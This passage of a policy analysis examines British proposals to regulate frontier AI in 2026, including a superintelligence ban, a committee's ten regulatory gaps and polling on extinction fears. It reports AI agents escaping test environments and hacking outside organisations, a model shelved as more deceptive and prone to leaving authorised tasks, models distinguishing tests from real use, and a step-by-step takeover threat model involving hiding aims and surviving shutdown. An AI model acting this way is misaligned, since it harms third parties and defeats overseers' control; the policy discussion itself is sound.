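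The same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that agents had been breaking loose inside OpenAI since May, and that the company gave only a partial public account at the end of July. They are among AI's most pessimistic critics, but the dates matter even to readers who reject their conclusions, because outsiders knew nothing for most of that period. In late September, OpenAI said that agents had escaped again, and it paused training for a second time.

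Breese also describes a growing number of reports in September and early October that agents from American frontier companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The research firm that disclosed the Canadian case described it as an attempted attack. No comparable case in Britain had come to light, but the reports added to the pressure on ministers to legislate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed agents' access to government systems among the incidents that had damaged public trust in AI.

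People disagree about how to describe such events. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Breese that they result from humans developing and deploying software, whatever anyone intended. On this view, OpenAI was responsible because only the developer and deployer could have changed the outcome. That seems right about blame and usefully corrects talk of machines going rogue, but it doesn't establish whether developers know how to prevent the next incident.

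An agent that attacks strangers to finish an exercise is also different from one that pursues an aim of its own. The harm to the strangers is much the same, but the difference matters a great deal to the argument about extinction, because the first kind of agent has no obvious reason to continue once the exercise is over.

OpenAI caught another problem before release when it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a month before the planned launch. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is evidence that a company's internal checks can work even when a launch is at stake, though the decision to hold the model back was OpenAI's alone. It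 is also evidence that a more advanced model is not automatically more obedient.

### AI that builds the next AI

None of these incidents came close to a permanent loss of control. Officials who worry about that are mainly concerned with how quickly future models could improve. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes how agents at AI companies already write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If this cycle ever ran without human involvement, it would be recursive self-improvement. The institute's staff also say that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

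The best public estimate of the present speed-up in AI progress comes from METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic gave access to internal data. According to White's (2026) letter to Liam Byrne of the business committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and most of the increase is probably due to AI doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of uncertainty from about 1.3 to 3 times. A year's progress would take a little over nine months at the low end, which a government could probably manage, and four months at the high end. Real research also includes many poorly specified tasks, which AI may speed up less.

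Byrne had asked about the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give them to the committee, because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason is respectable, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would worsen the problem that Byrne is worried about, but withholding the passages leaves MPs relying on a number they cannot check.

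AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, described the same difficulty on a larger scale when they wrote to Burnham in November. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, Self reports. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes their concern difficult to disprove, because they would expect clear evidence to be missing beforehand whether or not an acceleration was coming. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, which is a weaker claim than that those techniques will fail.

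### Could this end in catastrophe?

The broadest attempt at an expert consensus is the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with AISI providing the secretariat. In the 2026 edition, published in February, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed to permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

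The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Some thought such scenarios implausible, while others thought them likely enough, given how bad they would be, to deserve attention now. The dispute is partly about what future systems will be able to do, and partly about whether they would try to evade control and whether people would notice and stop them in time. The incidents of the following summer are better evidence about whether systems would try to evade control than about what future systems will be able to do. They are mixed evidence about whether people would act in time, since people did stop the agents, but in OpenAI's case apparently not for weeks.

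Narayan gave a short version of the sceptics' case at Labour's conference in September. He was worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and models that exceed their instructions, but he said the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential threat were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). To end human civilisation, an AI system would probably have to hold a harmful aim over a long period, hide it from its developers, obtain money and computing power, survive attempts to shut it down, and gain some physical means of killing or subduing billions of people. If each step had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 30% each, it would be about 0.2%.

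A sceptic can add that no model has yet completed the whole sequence, even in a simulation, and that defenders also get better AI. Forecasters in this field have confidently named many dates that passed without incident.

The multiplication is less persuasive than it looks because the steps are not independent. A system clever enough to deceive its developers is probably also better at getting money and avoiding shutdown, so the later steps become more likely once the first ones have happened. Some routes may also skip steps, for example if people voluntarily hand over control of armies and power grids because AI runs them better. There may also have been incidents that nobody detected. Narayan himself did not treat doubt about extinction as a reason to relax. He said that when people inside the companies say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously", and he called testing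 alone "clearly insufficient".

### Where the 10% comes from

Much of the argument at Westminster in the autumn of 2026 was about an estimate of the risk that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ahmed reports that the post had 175 million views. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* gives the period for his estimate as ten years. It also reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" when MPs questioned him about the dangers soon afterwards.

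Coxon and Hubinger made different predictions. Coxon described what colleagues thought could happen in about four years, without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for a ten-year period. Bill Gates, whom Ahmed also quotes, said that AI "in the wrong hands" could cause a billion deaths. He was talking about misuse, and even a disaster on that scale would leave most of humanity alive.

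Other experts' estimates vary widely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of debate between the two groups hardly changed their estimates. Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period.

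Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, forecasts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods. Someone could accept that forecast and still give a low probability of extinction in the next ten years, because they expect superhuman AI to take longer or governments to prevent it.

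All these figures are judgements, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a failure rate. To reach a single percentage, a forecaster has to guess how fast AI will improve, whether safety research will keep up and how governments will react. Answers to the 2023 survey varied with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many researchers had no settled number in mind. People who think AI could kill everyone are also more likely to choose jobs in AI safety, so a high average among safety researchers partly reflects who joins the field.

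The forecasters' track records help only a little in judging their estimates of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason not to rely on the superforecasters' low estimate for extinction, but forecasters can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics without underestimating its danger.

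Hubinger's estimate is a judgement, but it can still be useful to a government. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year for every person in the country. The Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on the public. The estimate could be 100 times too high and the risk would still be at that limit. This supports Sunak's old argument that an improbable catastrophe deserves attention. The estimate is a weaker guide to how much a country should spend or what it should forbid, because a reasonable person could move it by another factor of ten in either direction.

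### The model that AISI did not test

Tests of actual models become more valuable if expert judgement is this uncertain, and until autumn 2026 the voluntary arrangement seemed to provide them. In April, Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's evaluation of Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In June, a minister told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

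Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says it was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, although similar American organisations had access. Only approved partners in a programme for securing software could use the model, which limited the danger to the public. But its strong hacking skills and looser-than-usual safeguards gave AISI's cyber team particularly good reason to examine it.

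Critics took the episode as proof that the arrangement was too weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The same article also gives the case for patience. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, so Anthropic's choice might have been a one-off rather than a policy, and the next launch would give better evidence of which it was.

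On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and that OpenAI might do the same. By then the White House wanted American agencies to review new models first, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Access has since resumed, but the terms are still uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing models, so it is unclear whether companies may share them with foreign governments at all. Voluntary testing in the UK therefore depends on the consent of the US government as well as the developer.

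Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. Byrne asked in July to meet AISI. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, written for the Business and Trade Committee (2026), he complained that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. AISI staff gave evidence in October.

Even full co-operation before release would leave a gap, because developers use their strongest models internally first. Agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, months before the public heard about them, and a model can speed up AI research without ever going on sale. The business committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including weak controls on internal use and the lack of any legal power to obtain models.

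## How would the proposed laws on the most advanced AI work?

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would put legal limits on developers of the most advanced AI, who can currently refuse to let Britain test their models. The business committee wants a regulator that could demand evidence about a model, pause its training and stop its release. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wants Parliament to ban superintelligence, which is easier to explain but much harder to apply.

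### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September. The day before, the AI minister had told MPs about the summer's incidents, in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026) told them in *Artificial intelligence update* that "our ability to understand, secure, and control these systems must advance with them".

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The company that trains a system develops it, but deployment and operation could include a British business that only runs a system somebody else built abroad.

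The wording leaves unclear what counts as superintelligence and who would enforce the ban, which is common at this stage. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The MP needs only a title to begin with, and often publishes the full text just before second reading (the first debate on a bill's principles) or not at all.

If the ban simply created a criminal offence, the police would probably learn of a breach only after somebody had built the system. To find out sooner, somebody would need the power to inspect data centres and training records. A parallel US bill relies on deterrence. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

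Much of the organised support for a British ban comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs MPs and peers about the risk of extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. ControlAI published a letter of 11 September 2026 in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and other parties, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

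This group is unusually broad, but it includes only about one in 20 members of the two Houses. It is also smaller than the group that had asked for binding regulation, perhaps because a ban is harder to support, or because the letter came only three days after the bill.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. One signatory, Lord Goldsmith, tabled a written question on the same day about international regulation of superintelligent AI. The government replied in Hansard, without mentioning superintelligence, that existing regulators would continue to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, while AISI shared information about frontier models with its counterparts abroad. But on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

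The Commons had listed the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills come after those from the ballot, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". MPs do not appear to have debated Sobel's. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if they had debated the ban six days earlier. (The description may be loose, because Lake had been due to lead another Commons debate on the evening of 26 October.)

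Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to ask for similar things on both occasions. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that in October he planned to call for binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. In November he planned to call for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". That phrase seems to describe how an AI develops more than how clever it is, which could matter to anyone drafting a ban. Such debates oblige a minister to answer but do not change the law. When Burnham announced his own principles for AI safety on 30 November, they did not include a ban.

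### How to define something nobody has built

A court could not apply a ban on AI that "outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks" without knowing which tasks, which humans and by how much. A company might also not discover until after training that it had broken the law, when the dangerous system already existed.

Supporters of a superintelligence ban want the law to target precursors, meaning measurable signs that a developer is getting close. Parliament did something similar in 2001, when it banned human reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a human being. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. MPs did not have to define a clone, because they had banned an earlier step that any doctor would recognise.

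Computing power is the easiest precursor to measure. Developers know roughly how many calculations a training run uses, and several laws already rely on such figures. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. However, a fixed limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, an eighth as many and well below the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and would catch more harmless projects each time.

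They could start with a much lower limit. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that believes superintelligence is likely to cause extinction, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit leaves a large margin for error, but it would also stop companies from training new models on the scale of many already in use.

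A law could instead name dangerous abilities. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment. This is closer to what people fear, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so such a rule might already apply to models that British businesses rely on. Some supporters would welcome that, but ministers who want businesses to adopt AI would not. Testers also can't find out what a model can do until it exists, so developers would have to pause training at intervals for testing.

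The same plan would prohibit using AI to improve other AI at machine speed, the precursor most relevant to AISI's warning about recursive self-improvement. But the leading companies already use AI agents in their research, so Parliament would have to decide how much human involvement makes the practice acceptable. If the law required only that a person approve each step, a company could employ someone to approve everything without checking it. Data protection law already has this problem with officials who rubber-stamp a computer's decisions.

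Rules on any of the three kinds of precursor could restrict useful research. Supporters usually say they want to keep specialised AI, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and this is easy to exempt. A general-purpose model that helps with drug design is much harder to exempt, because the abilities that make it useful to a chemist may also make it dangerous. Safety researchers also need access to powerful models, and a ban on operating them would need an exemption for AISI's tests.

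If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a ban on superintelligence alone would have almost no downside, because there would be nothing to forbid. The downsides come from restricting precursors, which are systems that people can actually build. The ban is therefore hard to judge without knowing its thresholds, and MPs who agree on its title might disagree sharply about where to set them.

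### The developers are abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, a British ban would give little protection while a company in California could still build it.

A British ban would still have some effect. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff there. Parliament would have to decide whether an engineer in London who works on a model being trained in Texas counts as developing it in Britain. If so, the ban would affect some of the world's best researchers, though their employers could move them abroad. Parliament could also stop foreign companies from selling a prohibited system to British customers, as it already regulates foreign websites under the Online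 Safety Act.

Supporters mostly accept that domestic law is not enough, and see it as a first step towards an international agreement. The signatories of September's letter want Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing". A government that has banned something at home can ask others to follow without obvious hypocrisy, and Britain has the G20 presidency and AISI's expertise to offer. An agreement might also be easier to monitor than most software rules, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and specialised chips that very few companies make.

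But an agreement that only some countries join would probably work less well for superintelligence than for landmines. The 1997 treaty against landmines did a great deal of good without the United States, Russia or China, because each country that gave up mines made some people safer. With superintelligence, a single country outside the agreement could cause the disaster. A partial agreement might still delay superintelligence by slowing the supply of chips and researchers, but it could not offer the protection that "ban" suggests unless both the United States and China joined.

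### Is superintelligence already illegal in Britain?

At Labour's conference in September, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. His reasons were that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

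Lawyers who spoke to Breese disagreed about the copyright point. John Buyers of CMS said the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Developers train models on huge quantities of text and images, and copying these without permission can infringe copyright. But training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence for it. Even unlicensed training is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. A rich company might decide to pay them, and one that believed it was about to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to. The law also allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis in non-commercial research.

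Copyright law restricts models trained abroad even less. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then rejected a further claim of secondary infringement because the model did not store copies of Getty's works. Under that ruling, a company that trains a model in another country does not infringe copyright merely by offering it to British customers. Sobel's ban on deployment and operation would cover such a model.

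Narayan's point about infrastructure described 2026 better than it justified having no law. He put data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. The government had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts, roughly two to four times the 2024 estimate. Ministers want that growth, and Narayan told the same audience that he hoped for more capacity so that Britain could build its own models. The shortage is therefore a poor substitute for a prohibition, particularly since running a finished model takes far less power than training one.

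### The committee's ten gaps

The business committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after its first hearing, which is fast for a select committee, and published it on 18 November. The MPs, who come from three parties, list ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI and describe the report as the first in a series.

The most basic problem is that nobody has defined which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Without a limit, a regulator could learn that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone make a pathogen and still have no rule for deciding what to do. The committee thinks the government should make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. That will be difficult because, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, people disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

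Three of the gaps concern what outsiders can learn before release. AISI has no legal right to access a model, so Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it. Companies' safety claims are not independently verified. This matters because some of the evidence, such as Anthropic's removal of passages from METR's report, concerns the company's own operations and would not appear in a test of the model. Developers also do not have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model.

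This last gap could be the most important, because closing it would shift the burden of proof to developers. Today, AISI looks for dangers and reports those it finds. If developers had to show that a model was safe, uncertainty would count against release. The effect would depend on how much proof the law demanded. If AISI's directors are right about the lack of evidence for current safety techniques, a strict standard would effectively ban much more capable systems, without anyone having to define superintelligence. A looser standard might only lead developers to write long documents assuring the regulator that their models were safe.

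The committee also found weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Companies do not have to report such incidents. In September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether the existing reporting requirements were adequate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A hospital hacked by an AI agent would therefore have to report the attack quickly, but the developer that had lost control of the agent might not have to report anything.

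If testers find something alarming, no public body can restrict or halt the model on the grounds that it is dangerous. Only the developer can, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee adds that Britain has too few safeguards against irreversible releases, mainly those of open-weight models.

People harmed by AI also lack clear routes to compensation. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, hacking is a crime only if someone intended to gain access that they knew was unauthorised. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network and its developer didn't intend it to, there may be no offence, and the agent itself cannot be prosecuted. James Arnott, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Breese that it appears AI agents cannot be liable for fraud. The victim could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done, probably using records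 that the developer holds.

The tenth gap is protection for whistleblowers. British law protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. An engineer who thinks a lawful training run is reckless would have to rely on the health or safety category, and has no AI regulator to report it to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a witness in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later abandoned those terms. Better British law could help staff in London, though it would not have helped Kokotajlo much because he worked in San Francisco.

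Burnham's four principles, announced twelve days after the report, touch on several of these gaps. He wants companies to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check their work, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that Byrne published. But he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, so a company that declined would be in the same legal position as before.

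### Five approaches and a regulator

The committee does not think any single law would close all ten gaps. It sets out five approaches that might have to work together:

- Targeted rules for known risks, in the way that Parliament made it a crime to create sexualised deepfakes.
- A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.
- Digital rights, with remedies for the people affected, such as somebody whom police arrest because of a false face match.
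- Criminal penalties for people who misuse a model to do harm.
- International co-operation, including a convention on AI safety. The committee is already taking evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

Health and safety law shows how a general duty to prevent harm might work. Since 1974 employers have had to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, and if something goes wrong they must prove that they did. Because the duty is general, Parliament did not have to foresee every machine that a factory might buy. This would be valuable for AI, where a list of specific rules could be out of date within months. The weakness is that courts mostly enforce such duties after somebody has been hurt. Although fines are a reasonable response to preventable accidents, they would be useless after a catastrophe on the scale that AISI fears.

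The proposed regulator is meant to act earlier, with powers to require evidence, pause training and stop release. The European Commission has some similar powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Companies that sell in the EU already have to prepare for this, so a British regulator would add less work if it accepted similar documents than if it designed its own.

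The power to require evidence is probably the most useful and the easiest to enforce against a foreign company. The UK could require companies to hand over test results and give inspectors access as a condition of selling to British customers. American officials might object, though. If the White House told an American company to wait for US agencies while British law required it to submit the model immediately, the company would probably obey its own government.

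A regulator could also enforce an order to stop a release, at least when the company controls the model, because the company can block British users or refuse to sell to British businesses. This would protect people from a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, but it would do little about cyberattacks, because criminals in other countries could still use the model against British hospitals, while the hospitals' own security teams might lose access to it. A regulator would need to consider this before stopping a release, and could perhaps let defenders have the model first.

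The power to pause training would do the most to address loss of control, but it would be the hardest to use abroad. The regulator could not switch off a data centre in Texas. It could threaten to shut a company out of the British market, but a company that thought it was months from a decisive lead might accept that. The power would be much stronger over work in London, which would give companies an incentive to do that work elsewhere.

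The committee also wants to protect companies' voluntary co-operation with AISI. Companies may have shared their models and worries more freely because AISI could not punish them, and legal powers could make them more guarded. But voluntary access has already failed when it was most needed, and a company that is generally willing to co-operate should have little to fear from a rule that also binds its competitors.

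### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models weaken all of these powers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it, monitor its users or withdraw it. Once the company has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, alter it and remove the safeguards. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt and could become widely embedded in the British economy.

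Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion piece about American policy, argues that safety reviews are ineffective without a ban on models that fail them. It also quotes the usual objection, from the AI reporter Tony Peng, that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". Both points are persuasive. A regulator that could stop only closed models might delay a dangerous ability by just a few months, because open models are so close behind. But a British ban on a published Chinese model would mainly stop law-abiding businesses from using it.

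The time to intervene is therefore before a developer publishes a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, in which a developer's freedom to release weights would depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. For example, a developer might first offer a model through its own website, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if tests found no serious danger. This would work for a developer in London, but a Chinese company has no particular reason to follow British rules on staged release unless the convention that the committee wants includes China.

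Open models also have benefits. Small companies can use them without paying an American supplier, and outside researchers can examine them for bias as well as danger. After the White House interrupted AISI's access to American models, British officials might also reasonably value a capable model that nobody abroad could switch off. A blanket ban would give up these benefits to deal with a danger that only the most capable open models present. Tiers based on tested abilities would keep most of the benefits.

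### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company trains a new model in Texas. It uses the model internally for three months to write code and run experiments, and during that time an agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a stranger's server. The company fixes the problem as best it can, then offers the model to British customers through its website. The table compares what could happen at each stage, assuming that all the committee's gaps have been closed and that Parliament has given Sobel's ban a precursor threshold.

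| Stage | Today's rules | The committee's scheme | The ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in Texas | No British rule applies | The regulator can order a pause, but can enforce it only through the company's British business | Lawful in Texas, though staff in London who help might commit an offence |
| Internal use and the escape | The company can keep both private | The company must contain the model and report the escape | No effect unless the model is over the threshold |
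| Testing | AISI tests the model if the company agrees | The company must provide access and evidence of safety | Somebody must find out whether the model is over the threshold |
| British release | No permission needed | The regulator can stop it | Illegal over the threshold, otherwise as today |
| After release | Existing regulators can act within their own fields | New incidents must be reported, and victims have clearer remedies | Operating the model is illegal if it is over the threshold |

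Today's rules offer a little more protection than the table might suggest. If the model misused personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office could order the company to stop. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power to force ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023. But the regulator would have to find a breach of privacy law. The escape in Texas would not be a breach unless it involved the personal data of people in Britain, and the commissioner might never hear about it.

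Under the committee's scheme, the regulator would learn of the escape before the British launch. Officials could ask for the logs, have independent experts repeat the test and delay the release until the company had shown that its fix worked. Meanwhile, the model would remain in use in Texas, and customers in other countries might already have it.

The ban would not cover this model if it fell below the threshold, even though it had already hacked a third party. If it was above the threshold, releasing it in Britain would be a crime however well the company had contained it. Officials would need to know which side of the threshold it was on, and the company might be the only organisation with the evidence. Enforcing a ban would therefore require most of the committee's powers of access and verification, which would be useful even without a ban.

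## Does attention to extinction risk draw attention away from present harms?

Alex Sobel's ban on superintelligence would have done nothing for Alvi Choudhury, the software engineer whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. Many campaigners against discrimination argue that talk of extinction makes cases like his harder to fix. In 2023 this was mainly a complaint about one summit's agenda, but it has since become a general charge of distraction. The charge combines three claims that could be true or false separately: that warnings of extinction change what the public worries about, that they use up ministers' time and money, and that they help large developers by steering regulation away from the products they already sell. The evidence is best on the first claim, and mostly counts against it.

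### What extinction headlines do to people's worries

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

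Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February (3,000 in the US) | May (1,500 in the UK, 1,500 in the US) | June (4,800 in the US) |
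|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the effect would appear as negative values in the last three rows, which contain only one. In February, the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

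The one negative result matters more for Britain than for America, though, because it comes from the only experiment with British participants. The drop was small, under half a point on a ten-point scale, and narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, where the cut-off is 0.05). It may well have been due to chance. It disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June, but they asked only Americans. The evidence that British people are not distracted from present harms is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

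The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, on people who had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so they could not show what years of such coverage do. There is little reason to suspect that the researchers wanted to find that extinction warnings don't distract from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced the result by calling existential warnings "sci-fi doom", so any bias probably ran the other way.

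British polling from around the Bletchley summit offers a rough check outside the laboratory. In spring 2023, 17% of Britons thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential when the subject came up, while 52% thought first of its everyday effects, such as on jobs (YouGov, 2023). In the week of the summit, after months of warnings, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported figures of 18% and 50%.

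Some campaigners who worry about catastrophe have concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, relationships or mental health. They give psychological reasons for this, including people's reluctance to think about death. If they are right, campaigners on extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

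### What the British public worries about

Britons can appear very worried about extinction or unconcerned by it, depending on the poll question. When YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023, still well below nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%). Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked a similar question without a list and estimated that only 9% of British adults would name AI.

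In December 2025, by contrast, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Its polls that month covered 1,287 and 1,187 adults. These results are compatible, because somebody can be fairly concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone. In *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026), a single-question poll from 10 September, YouGov asked whether that outcome was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording measures something different again. People who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 50% could both reasonably answer "realistic", and their answers don't show what the government should do first.

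The most detailed British evidence on present harms comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, before extinction had become a political subject. The second survey, published under the same title (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025), covered 3,513 people across the UK in autumn 2024. Both surveys asked about particular uses of AI rather than AI in general.

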